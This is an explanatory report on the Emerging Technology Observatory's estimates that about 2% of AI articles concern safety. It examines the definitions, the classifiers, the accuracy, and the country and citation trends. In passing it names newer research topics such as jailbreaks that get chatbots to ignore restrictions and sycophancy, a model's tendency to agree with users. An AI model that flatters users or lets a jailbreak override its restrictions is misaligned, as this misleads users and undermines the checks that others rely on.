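# Georgetown's 2024 count of AI safety research: methods, findings and the dispute over definition

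## What the Observatory published and why it was noticed

AI safety research aims to find, prevent or limit unintended behaviour in AI systems. On 3 April 2024, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University in Washington, published *The state of global AI safety research*, which estimated that about 2% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. ETO defined the field broadly, including work on biased or unexplainable models. Within two months, the press had reported the figure and the journal *Science* had published a similar one.

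### Georgetown's data and who pays for it

ETO is part of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown. According to CSET's *Who We Are*, the centre's staff write non-partisan analysis of new technology and advise national security policymakers. CSET started ETO in 2022 to turn its own data into free public tools.

The known funders are philanthropies. CSET opened in January 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Alongside its coverage of the findings from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), the news site Semafor reported that the total from Open Philanthropy had passed $100 million by April 2024. Semafor described Open Philanthropy as a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a major advocate of AI safety. On ETO's *Support*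 pages, its staff thank Open Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, and name the Musk Foundation as an earlier funder. A Sloan grant paid for part of the work on topic classifications, the labels that mark an article as AI safety, robotics or another subject.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) based its count on the Merged Academic Corpus, a database of scholarly articles that held about 260 million records in 2024 and now holds more than 280 million. The corpus combines five sources: the commercial database The Lens, the open catalogues OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, the preprint server arXiv, and Papers with Code, a site for machine learning articles. The same article often appears in several of these. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus, two records are merged if they share, for example, a title and an abstract, or a title and a publication year. Otherwise,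 a paper that came out first as a preprint and then at a conference could be counted twice. Licences on the commercial data keep the raw corpus private, so outsiders can read ETO's totals but cannot rerun the count on the same data.

The *ETO Research Almanac*, which Arnold, Melot and colleagues released on 19 May 2023, is a dashboard built on the corpus. A visitor picks a topic and sees the number of English-language articles on it, how fast that number is growing, and which countries, universities and companies the authors come from. When the Emerging Technology Observatory announced the tool, its first example question was how much English-language AI research concerns AI safety. Visitors could look up an answer more than ten months before the post.

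CSET's Map of Science, launched in October 2021, groups articles that often cite one another into clusters, because such papers usually share a subject. It had more than 85,000 clusters by the end of 2023 (CSET, 2023). *Big changes to the Map of Science*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), explains that ETO later changed the method because papers that cite each other sometimes cover different subjects. The newer clusters also require similar wording in titles and abstracts.

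### What a share of papers measures

A bibliometric count is a count of publications based on their metadata (titles, abstracts, dates, authors, affiliations and citations), without anyone reading the articles in full. A publication share is one such count divided by another, in this case safety articles as a fraction of all AI articles in the same corpus and period.

The safety count gives every article equal weight, so a four-page workshop paper adds as much as a paper that took a large team two years. A company that spends heavily on testing its models but publishes nothing doesn't add to the count. The share therefore does not measure what fraction of AI money or researchers goes to safety, or how good the work is.

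The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Almanac calls research output a single, incomplete indicator and warns against using it alone to judge which countries or organisations are ahead. It also says that the Observatory cannot know how much research, especially military and commercial research, never becomes public. Counting that hidden work could raise or lower the safety share, because it would add to both the safety articles and the AI total. The direction depends on whether companies are more secretive about safety than about the rest of their AI work.

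### A data note and its sequels

ETO published the post in April 2024, after some months of improving the data behind its tools, as the first in a series of findings by topic. The post is short and consists mostly of figures from the Almanac on volume, growth, countries and citations. ETO added some themes from prominent clusters on the Map of Science, among them data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from), algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. The post has no methods section and gives no margin of error. It does include two of the main caveats, that the figures leave out articles published only in Chinese and research that is not public. For the rest, ETO referred readers to its documentation, which they also need in order to judge how far to trust the 2% figure.

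In 2025 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) added data through 2023 to the count and published *Still a drop in the bucket*, which again put the share at about 2%. ETO also wrote there that it believed the 2024 post was the most systematic analysis of global AI safety research published up to that time. In 2026 ETO updated every Almanac page to cover 2019 to 2024. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* announced eleven new topic pages and reported highlights on autonomous systems and AI in medicine. It did not single out safety, but the new numbers are on the Almanac's AI safety page.

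Each of the three periods covers six calendar years and starts one year later than the previous one, so consecutive releases overlap by five years. A share that stays at 2% from one release to the next is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it would be if the periods did not overlap.

### The 2022 brief

Two years before the post, CSET had looked for safety research by a different method, searching the Map of Science. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) covers only technical work in three areas. Robustness research deals with systems that generally work well but fail in certain circumstances, such as when someone alters a few pixels of a photo to fool an image classifier. Interpretability research tries to work out what goes on inside a model. In reward learning, a system learns its objective from people, whereas developers usually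 write the objective down in advance.

The researchers began with categories and keywords from three overviews of the field: one from DeepMind, one academic literature review, and Open Philanthropy's list of example topics for its AI fellowship. The keywords included "adversarial example", "inverse reinforcement learning" and "AI alignment". They left out "distributional shift", a real safety topic, because the phrase is common throughout machine learning. A cluster became a candidate if at least 5% of its papers contained a keyword and at least half of its papers were AI papers. This produced 42 candidate clusters.

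Next they read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and threw out the clusters that were mainly about something else, such as spelling correction, which presumably got in through the keyword "error correction". Thirteen clusters remained. For each of these, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample large enough to estimate the share of relevant papers to within ten percentage points, and dropped the cluster if fewer than 40% of its papers were relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers in total.

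| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers, range across clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79% to 96% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79% to 86% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62% to 81% |

The reward learning row is the least reliable. In their appendix, Toner and Acharya give lower estimates for two of its clusters, 56% and 59%, and question how well the area fits under "AI safety", since much of the work was ordinary robotics.

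The Observatory concluded that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research. Nearly 2,000 clusters on the Map consisted mostly of AI papers, and these held over 1.9 million papers. The 15,000 safety papers equal about 0.8% of that total. The Observatory called the brief an initial, exploratory look, and the method cannot support a firmer claim about the whole field.

The method counts either all of a cluster's papers or none of them, which causes two errors, though both can be estimated. If the relevance estimates in the main text are right, about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers counted belong to the three areas and the other 2,500 do not. By the same arithmetic, the count missed only about 530 relevant papers in the five clusters that failed the last test.

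No one knows how many safety papers are scattered across other clusters. Toner and Acharya acknowledge that a study of reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning may sit in a big cluster on deep reinforcement learning, where safety papers are a small minority. They also did not search for work on bias or fairness, which ETO's later definition includes. The count even omitted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei and colleagues turned philosophical worries about AI into technical problems for machine learning researchers. It was in a cluster of 1,268 papers that also contained popular books on superintelligence and the singularity. Fewer than half of the papers in that cluster were AI papers, so the rules excluded the cluster, and Toner and Acharya described it in an appendix instead.

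The 1.9 million figure has the same defect. It includes non-AI papers in clusters that are mostly AI and leaves out AI papers in clusters that are mostly medicine or physics.

The exercise also could not easily become an annual series. CSET rebuilt the Map in August 2021, before the brief was published, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their old form when it came out. Keyword lists also go out of date, as CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* points out. For the Almanac, ETO stopped using clusters and had a statistical model classify each article separately. Measuring a share of a field requires something like this, though a model also makes mistakes.

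### How the number travelled

Semafor got the findings of the 2024 post before anyone else. Its article presented the 2% as a sign that there was more talk than data about safety, and as raising a question about public and private priorities, though it acknowledged that 30,000 safety papers might sound like a lot for such a new technology. The article also included two points that affect how the figure can be interpreted. Technology companies would say that safety is part of their ordinary work, whether or not it leads to a paper. Much of the research counted also predates ChatGPT, and the big companies have published less since its release.

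By 5 April, coverage of the count had begun to get details wrong. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gives the share as "less than 2%" in its summary and as 2% further down. It also says the researchers analysed over 260 million publications, but that is the size of the entire corpus, which covers every subject, and the share is calculated only from the AI articles in it.

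The most prominent use came on 20 May 2024, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote in *Science* that an estimated 1–3% of AI publications are on safety (*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, 2024). They cited the 2022 brief and the Almanac's AI safety page. They had read the page on 12 February, seven weeks before ETO's post, so they did not get the number from the post, although the post and the page draw on the same dashboard.

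The two citations are also not fully independent. Both are to CSET work that used versions of the same corpus, and Ashwin Acharya, who co-wrote the brief, is one of the *Science* paper's 25 authors. Bengio and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at their range. It looks like ETO's 2% figure from the Almanac, plus or minus one percentage point, because 2% is the midpoint and the brief's estimate is below the range.

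Bengio and colleagues used the range to support their claim that humanity is putting vast sums into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. Later in the paper they call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The range is a share of papers and the third is a share of money, so the two figures alone don't show that safety's share should grow more than tenfold. The share of papers may be a fair proxy for the share of spending in universities, where papers are much of what research money buys, but it is a poor one in companies that don't publish their results, and those companies are among the ones being asked to spend a third.

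## How an article came to count as safety research

AI safety has no journal of record and no separate category in the main research repositories, so ETO had to write a definition before it could count articles. Its staff applied the definition by hand to a few thousand articles, then built a model to classify the rest as they would have.

### The definition

ETO published its definition on 20 June 2023, a month after the Almanac opened. The definition covers research focused on making AI systems work as intended in real-world conditions, with minimal adverse side effects. The idea is that good laboratory results may not carry over to actual use, where data can differ from the training data and some users may enter malicious inputs.

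An article qualifies only if safety is its main subject. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. Developers often don't say what they intend, so annotators assume developers don't intend outcomes that a reasonable outsider would condemn. A credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates by race therefore fails at its intended function, even if it predicts defaults well. Side effects count only if they follow directly from what the deployed system does, so an article on how large-scale AI might eventually destabilise some governments falls outside the definition.

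Explainability ordinarily counts. So do alignment with human values and intentions, the monitoring and control of AI systems, and reward specification, which means getting a system to pursue the goal its designers had in mind. On other subjects the line runs between close neighbours:

| Subject | Ordinarily counts | Ordinarily does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Robustness to noise, attacks or unfamiliar data; testing in deployment | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
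| Fairness and ethics | Building a specific idea of fairness into a system | Theory or argument about what fairness should mean |
| Data | Unwanted bias in training data | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Governance | Measures that affect how a system performs or what harm it does | Most public policy research |
| Security | Attacks on AI systems | AI that detects intrusions or prevents crime |
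| Writing about the field | Reviews of the strengths and weaknesses of techniques | Research agendas, polls of researchers, bibliometric studies |

ETO illustrates the fairness and ethics row with two imaginary articles on utilitarianism, the theory that judges acts by their consequences. The first argues that utilitarianism is better than an ethics of duties and that AI developers should therefore favour it. It probably doesn't count as safety research, though it might influence how someone later programs a system. The second describes methods for making AI systems adhere to utilitarian values, or ways in which they might violate them. It probably does count, because it deals directly with how a system behaves.

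The same test excludes a paper on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. Better training may make a system more accurate, which has some bearing on robustness, but the connection is too indirect for the paper to count as safety research.

The definition covers a broad range of topics but is strict about how directly a paper must address them. ETO's own count doesn't qualify as safety research because it is a bibliometric study. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the 2022 brief missed because of the cluster it was in, would probably be left out again, because research agendas don't count and a paper is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to define questions for future work.

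Governance is the hardest category to apply. ETO leaves out most policy research because it concerns incentives for other people to build safer systems, not how to build them. A paper on mandatory audits could be counted or excluded. When an article's subject or its relevance to AI is unclear, annotators assume that it doesn't qualify, which slightly lowers the count.

### The AI filter

Before the safety model runs on an article, a separate classifier has to identify the article as AI research. That classifier was trained on papers from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags for their papers and volunteer editors check them. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) labeled a paper as AI research if it had at least one of six tags (artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics) and as non-AI research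 otherwise. They used these labeled papers to train SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers and the citations between them.

The classifier was then tested on 234,353 other arXiv papers. Of the papers it flagged, 89% truly belonged (its precision), and it flagged 87% of all the papers that belonged (its recall). *AI on AI* (Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham, 2024) gives the main argument for using tags that authors assign at publication, which is that the labels change along with the field.

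The filter does less well on papers from thirteen leading AI conferences, recognising 81% of them even though its training data included many of the same papers. It missed, for example, a 2014 paper on correcting for selection bias in causal inference. Any safety paper that the filter misses is left out of the safety count.

The filter also sets the denominator of the safety share, so a different filter would have changed the share even if the safety model never made a mistake. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods of finding AI research in an earlier version of the corpus, restricted to publications since 2010. Together the methods picked out five million publications, but all four agreed on only about 595,000. The arXiv-trained classifier found 2.7 million, and a method based on Map of Science clusters found 1.7 million. ETO had good grounds for choosing the arXiv classifier, which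 had the best recall on the conference papers and the best overall score on arXiv.

### Labelling by hand

arXiv has no safety tag to learn from, so ETO made its own labels. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, staff gathered articles that might be relevant, including AI articles from the corpus and recent papers from conferences, workshops and open-source repositories with some connection to safety. They read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time, which leaves about 64 articles in dispute.

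Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. ETO doesn't say how many of the 256 articles each side marked as safety. If both marked 31%, roughly the proportion that ETO's accuracy figures imply for a different part of the labelled data, random labelling would produce agreement on 57% of articles. The readers' Cohen's kappa, a score on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, would then be about 0.42, which statisticians usually call moderate.

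Experts would probably disagree about less than a quarter of all AI research, because these readers were judging plausible candidates and would presumably have had little trouble with an ordinary paper on machine translation. Still, the disagreement means that a classifier's accuracy on these articles is only its agreement with one group of readers. Another group using the same written definition might have classified some of the articles differently.

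### From 83 rules to a model

ETO then expanded its set of 2,806 labels through weak supervision, in which people write rules and software uses them to produce training labels. Each rule, called a labelling function, either gives an item a label or returns nothing. The rules can be crude, because the software estimates how reliable each one is. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) describes the technique as a way to avoid slow labelling by hand. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, built an early system of this kind, and ETO used a platform called Snorkel Flow.

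In an invented example with three rules, rule A labels an article as safety if its abstract contains "adversarial example", and rule B does the same for "explainable". Rule C labels an article as not safety if it appeared in a farming journal. Suppose a farming journal published "Explainable neural networks for wheat yields", and the abstract contains "explainable" but not "adversarial example". Rule B labels the article as safety, rule C labels it as not safety, and rule A gives it no label.

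To settle the conflict, the software compares the rules' labels across thousands of articles. The more often a rule agrees with the others, the more accurate it probably is. If the software estimates that B is right 90% of the time and C 60%, starts from even odds, and assumes that the two rules err independently, the odds that the wheat article is about safety are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1. The article then goes into the training data as 86% likely to be about safety, without anyone having read it.

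An ordinary classifier then trains on these "weak" labels and can flag safety articles that the rules miss. "Stickers that hide stop signs from a car's camera" contains neither "adversarial example" nor "explainable", but the classifier may flag it because "stop signs" and "camera" appeared in many articles that rule A had labelled as safety.

ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones and split the total into 15% for developing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training. Staff ended up with 83 rules for labelling articles. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or date ranges in the title, abstract, venue or publication year. The other 14 used groups of similarly worded articles, labelling an article according to its group. ETO kept a rule only if at least 74% of its labels on the development set were correct. In that set, 99% of articles matched at least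 one rule, the average article matched 5.3, and the rules contradicted one another on about a tenth of articles.

The final model is a logistic regression, which gives each feature of an article a weight, adds up the weights and converts the sum into a probability. ETO ran it on all English-language AI articles in the corpus.

ETO's date rules used publication year because ETO thought it would help separate safety work from unrelated work. That is reasonable for classifying a single article but awkward for measuring growth. If a recent date makes the model more likely to flag an article, part of any rise in the count comes from the date rules. ETO's documentation doesn't list the 83 rules or the final weights, so the size of this effect is unclear.

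### What the accuracy figures imply

ETO reports that the safety model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the validation set. Its F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was 76.3%, and its macro-averaged F1 was 82.5%.

ETO gives no further figures, but these are enough to work out what the validation set looked like. The calculation that follows is not ETO's. It assumes that the macro average is the plain mean of two F1 scores, one for safety articles and one for all others, which is the usual meaning. The F1 for the other articles must then be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3 = 88.7%. Only one mix of articles fits all of these scores. Per 1,000 validation articles, it looks like this:

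| | Model flagged | Model did not flag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, according to staff | 246 | 62 |
| Not safety, according to staff | 91 | 601 |

About 31% of the validation articles were therefore safety research, and the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the others.

That error rate can't hold across AI research as a whole, because a model that wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary AI articles would count more than a tenth of the field as safety research. The model flagged about 2.5% (the Observatory's 30,000 safety articles out of roughly 1.2 million). The non-safety articles in the validation set must have been harder to classify than typical ones, which fits the way ETO chose articles for labelling.

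Precision across the whole corpus could be better or worse than 73%. Typical AI articles are easier to reject, but there are far more of them, so even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. Precision would stay at 73% only if the model wrongly flagged about 0.7% of non-safety articles. At 1.3%, it would drop to 50%. Schoeberl and colleagues likewise couldn't calculate the AI filter's precision or recall on the full corpus, because nobody had labelled its articles.

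It is still possible to see how much the unknown precision matters. Multiplying the flagged share by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the articles that the model missed:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

With 2.5% flagged, the formula gives these results:

| Precision across the corpus | True share if recall is 79.8% | True share if recall is 60% |
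|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 73% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 2.8% | 3.8% |

The table includes a 60% column because recall may also be lower outside the validation set. ETO took some of its candidates from safety-related workshops and conferences, where authors tend to use the field's standard terms. A paper in a radiology journal about a scanner model that fails at a new hospital may be harder to identify.

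The validation set was also small. If ETO divided its hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the set contained only about 420 articles, of which about 130 were safety articles. Sampling error alone would then be roughly seven percentage points either way for both precision and recall.

Under ETO's definition, the true share is probably between 1.5% and 4%. Safety is a small part of AI research anywhere in that range, but the uncertainty is too large to draw conclusions from a difference between, say, 2% and 2.5%.

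### Newer vocabulary

The Observatory already had its safety classifier when it launched the Almanac in May 2023. Since then, researchers have written much about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions, and about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Rules from early 2023 may not cover these terms, yet the later updates count articles through 2024.

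CSET has seen a word list fail this way. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested 100 search terms and patterns for AI that they had drawn up in early 2019. Measured against arXiv's tags, the list did best on papers from 2019, with an F1 of 0.61, and steadily worse on papers from each earlier year. The test looked back at earlier papers, but a list should do at least as badly on later ones, which can contain terms that didn't exist when it was written.

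The safety model can catch some papers that lack the exact phrases in its rules, because it learns from more than those phrases. A paper on jailbreaks, for example, will often mention adversarial attacks too, so the model may well flag it. A paper on sycophancy is easier to miss. "Alignment" can also mean matching images to text, and a growing number of such papers could add false alarms. ETO has published no accuracy figures by year that would show whether missed papers or false alarms have the larger effect.

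Georgetown has not reported retraining the safety classifier. The change log for the corpus, which runs to October 2025, lists new subjects, new data sources and updated models for research fields, but no changes to the classifier. The Observatory's 2026 announcement of refreshed data doesn't mention retraining either, so the later counts probably come from the 2023 model.

The AI filter is easier to update than the safety filter because arXiv authors keep supplying new tags, and CSET has updated it. CSET also used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to classify articles on two newer subjects, large language models and chip design, by summarising each article in a sentence and then classifying the summary. In CSET's evaluation, this method identified research into developing language models with 88% precision and 100% recall. Toney-Wails and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could sort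 arXiv papers into AI and non-AI with 94% accuracy, close to the 96% of a specially trained SPECTER model. Language models might be less accurate on safety, which has a vaguer boundary than AI, but using them to relabel the safety articles would take much less reading by staff than labelling the original 2,806 articles did.

### ETO's caveats and the open labels

ETO asks people to treat its numbers as estimates. Its documentation says that different methods could produce different results, and the Observatory's 2025 post acknowledges that the model sometimes produces false positives. ETO also warns that its definition is broad by design, so readers with a narrower idea of safety may have a different body of research in mind. These caveats are a fair answer to the charge of false precision, but they don't indicate whether "about 2%" could mean 1% or 4%.

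On 22 April 2024, less than three weeks after the post on AI safety, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) released a dataset that adds its labels to the open catalogue OpenAlex, so outsiders can now examine them. The labels come from the same classifiers as those in the closed corpus. Every article that passes the AI filter has a true-or-false label for safety, and the others have none. ETO updates the file monthly, and the version that CSET (2026) posted on 25 May is a free download of 2.8 gigabytes. OpenAlex is only one of the corpus's five sources, so totals from the file won't match the Almanac's exactly.

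Anyone with this file could estimate the missing precision figure by drawing 400 flagged articles at random and reading their abstracts. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points, at least under one reader's interpretation of the definition. Estimating recall would take much more work. If ETO's validation scores held for the whole corpus, only about five in every 1,000 unflagged AI articles would be safety research, so a reader would have to go through thousands of abstracts to find a useful number of misses. A quicker way to test for the vocabulary problem is to search OpenAlex for AI articles with "jailbreak" or "sycophancy" in the title and see how many have the safety label.

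## What the counts show about share, growth and countries

The Emerging Technology Observatory's (ETO's) 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022 were about 2.5% of its 1.2 million AI articles. ETO reported the share as 2%, and since both totals are round numbers, the exact share may have been slightly under 2.5%. Established branches of AI were much larger. Another ETO post, *The state of global AI research*, counted about 400,000 articles on computer vision, 185,000 on robotics (about six for every safety article) and 135,000 on natural language processing.

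### A rising share

Between 2017 and 2022, annual AI safety output grew 315%, while AI output as a whole grew 121%. Safety's share of each year's AI articles must therefore have nearly doubled (4.15 / 2.21 ≈ 1.9). The 2% figure is an average over those six years.

The posts give no yearly figures, but assuming constant growth gives a rough picture of the rise. Growth of 33% a year in safety output and 17% in AI output would produce the published growth rates. To match the published totals as well, safety would have gone from about 2,200 of 130,000 AI articles in 2017 (1.7%) to 9,100 of 287,000 in 2022 (3.2%). Actual growth was surely less even.

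The rise in AI safety's share of research is more certain than the share itself. If the safety classifier overcounts by the same proportion every year, the error cancels out when one year's share is divided by another's. But the classifier's accuracy may have changed over time, in which case the error wouldn't cancel.

In its April 2025 update, the Emerging Technology Observatory counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312% and an especially big jump in 2023. It again gave the share as about 2%. A share of exactly 2% would require 2.25 million AI articles, but the Almanac now has only about 1.8 million for the later period of 2019 to 2024, so the share was probably closer to 2.5% again.

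The newest figures are on ETO's *Research Almanac* site, last updated on 11 August 2026. Its country tables are enough to work out the totals. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO lists as 21% of the total. Allowing for rounding in this and the other rows, the total must be between 55,000 and 57,500. The same calculation on ETO's table for all AI research gives 1.8 to 1.9 million articles, so safety now makes up about 3% of AI research.

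| | 2024 release | 2025 release | 2026 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2017–22 | 2018–23 | 2019–24 |
| Safety articles | 30,000 | 45,000 | 55,000–57,500 (derived) |
| Safety share of AI articles | 2% (2.5% by division) | about 2% | about 3% (derived) |
| All safety articles: US | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| All safety articles: China | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top-cited safety articles: US | 58% | 44% | 30% |
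| Top-cited safety articles: China | 20% | 18% | 16% |

### Citations

The average safety article in the first release had 33 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In the second release, the figures were 28 and 16. Safety articles tend to be newer because the field is growing faster. Newer articles have had less time to collect citations, so the gap would probably be wider between articles of the same age.

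A small number of papers receive most of these citations. In the current data, American safety articles average 48.1 citations each, but the 1,643 that are among the top-cited 10% average 235.3. These make up 14% of the articles and receive about 68% of the citations. The rest average about 18, compared with about 11 for American AI articles outside the top 10%, so safety's advantage doesn't come only from a few famous papers.

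### How countries get credit

ETO uses whole counting. If one author of an article works in Texas and another in Tokyo, ETO counts the article once for the United States and once for Japan, but only once in the world total. Country shares can therefore add up to more than 100%.

The main alternative is fractional counting. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses it for AI research in general. If an article has four authors in the US, one in China and one in France, the US gets four-sixths of an article and the other two countries get one-sixth each. Under ETO's rule, whole counting, all three would get a full article. Whole counting favours countries whose researchers often work with colleagues abroad, but it can't explain the US lead over China in safety, because a joint American-Chinese paper adds one to both.

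Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's AI data, explains that authors count toward the country of the institution where they worked when the article came out, regardless of their nationality. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts toward the United States.

### Why the American share fell

The American share of safety articles fell by almost half between the first release and the third. Part of the decline is real, but the releases can't show how much.

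The American share comes to 12,000 articles in the first release (40% of 30,000), 13,500 in the second (30% of 45,000) and 11,829 in the third. The drop between the second and third releases must come from changes in the data. The third period differs from the second only by removing 2018 and adding 2024, so with unchanged data, the drop would mean that Americans published nearly 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. By ETO's current figures, American output in 2024 was 66% higher than in 2019.

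ETO changed the data between those two releases. According to ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, CSET built a new system for matching authors to institutions in the Merged Academic Corpus. The system added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others, which lowered some publication counts. CSET also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, which removed about 7% of the corpus's publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, so it probably had little effect on country shares, but the new affiliations could have had a much larger effect.

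The change from the first release to the second is also odd, because the total rose by about 15,000 articles but the American count rose by only about 1,500. It seems unlikely that the American contribution fell so far in a single year. According to the 2025 post, US authors "dropped a couple percentage points relative to European authors," and the difference might not be meaningful. But in the two posts' own figures, the American lead over Europe shrank from 21 percentage points to 12 among all safety articles, and from 43 to 27 among the top-cited ones.

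ETO may have been comparing the new figures with revised versions of the old ones. That would also explain why the 2025 post calls growth of 312% a notable uptick, when the first post had reported 315%. If so, much of the apparent American decline between the first two releases also resulted from revisions to the data.

Missing affiliations lower every country's share, because an article with no known country still counts toward the total. This seems to affect safety more than other AI research. The ten leading countries' shares add up to about 57% for safety and about 70% for AI. Japan, in tenth place, has 931 safety articles, and it would take another 26 countries with that many to account for the rest, so many of the remaining articles probably have no recorded country. If a quarter of all safety articles had none, the American share of the others would be 28%.

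The data have the largest gaps for the most recent articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) warns that data from the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles in OpenAlex, one of the corpus's five sources. In a September 2025 copy of the database, 95% of the articles from 2023 named an author's institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. The decline began with articles from 2024, the last year of ETO's current period. ETO also uses other sources, so its gaps may be smaller.

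Comparing figures within the 2026 release avoids most of the problems of comparing one release with another. Among the ten leading countries, safety research grew slowest in the US. If each country's output grew at a constant rate, the US share of the ten countries' combined credits fell from about 48% in 2019 to 30% in 2024. Missing affiliations in 2024 could distort this somewhat, but American safety research most likely kept growing while research elsewhere grew faster.

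### Safety as a part of each country's AI research

The US publishes more AI safety research than China, even though China publishes more AI research overall. In the first release, 18% of AI articles had American authors and 25% had Chinese authors. These shares work out to 216,000 American articles, of which about 12,000 (5.6%) were on safety, and 300,000 Chinese articles, of which about 3,600 (1.2%) were on safety.

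Semafor published similar figures for 2017 to 2021, when 5% of 172,621 American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones were on safety. The small difference in the US figure could come from the shorter period or from rounding.

The current tables allow the same comparison for nine of the ten largest producers of safety research. The exception is Australia, which produced 1,186 safety articles. The tables don't list its AI total because it isn't among the ten largest producers of AI research.

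| Country | Safety articles, 2019–24 | Safety growth | AI growth | Safety as a share of the country's AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 35% | 4.5% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 119% | 1.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 43% | 3.9% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 48% | 3.2% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 43% | 3.4% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 11% | 2.9% |
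| Italy | 1,047 | 176% | 70% | 2.5% |
| Japan | 931 | 130% | 14% | 1.6% |

AI safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all nine countries. Safety's share of AI output rose by a factor of about 1.2 in the US, 2.1 in China and 5 in India. These ratios are less sensitive to missing affiliations than the world shares, because an article with no known country is absent from both the country's safety count and its AI count. They could still be too low if safety articles lack a known country more often than other AI articles.

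India's growth rate is so high partly because it published few safety articles in 2019. If each country grew at a constant rate, India would have gone from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, China from about 460 to 2,100, and the US from about 1,500 to 2,500. China may therefore have been much closer to the US by 2024 than the six-year totals suggest.

Among top-cited articles, the US has 30% of those on AI safety and China has 16%. In AI as a whole, China now leads the US by 33% to 24%, but in the first release the US led by 36% to 31%.

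### Research published only in Chinese

The Almanac includes an article only if it has an English title or abstract. Articles in many Chinese journals are left out even if they have English abstracts, because the corpus's sources don't cover those journals. Earlier versions of the corpus covered Chinese journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to the sources that supplied them. ETO attributes this loss to Chinese policies.

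China's 12% therefore understates its share of all published safety research. To match the US, China would need about 5,000 more safety articles. If safety made up the same 1.5% of the missing literature, the Almanac would have to be missing about 340,000 Chinese AI articles, three-quarters as many as it already has. ETO has no count of the missing articles, so it can't rule out a gap that large.

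The loss of access also makes China's steady 12% harder to interpret. Some articles that ETO once counted may be missing from later releases, which would hide part of China's growth. The comparison between China's safety research and its AI research is less affected, unless Chinese-language journals publish an unusually large or small amount of safety work.

### Universities and companies

Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley come next. Google is seventh with 363. The ten largest producers together account for at most 8% of all safety articles.

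The ranking of institutions depends on the release and on which articles ETO includes. In the first release, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford were among the leaders, but Google came first among top-cited articles. In the second, Google was first overall and Carnegie Mellon was first among top-cited articles. Tsinghua was the only non-US institution in that release's overall top ten. Tsinghua now leads in top-cited articles with 145, followed by Carnegie Mellon with 126 and Google with 119.

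The Chinese Academy of Sciences rose from outside the top ten to third place. The new affiliation system is a more plausible cause than the additional year of articles, which is unlikely to have produced so large a change. The corpus also doesn't group parts of an organisation under their parent, so Google's total may leave out articles whose authors listed one of its divisions as their affiliation.

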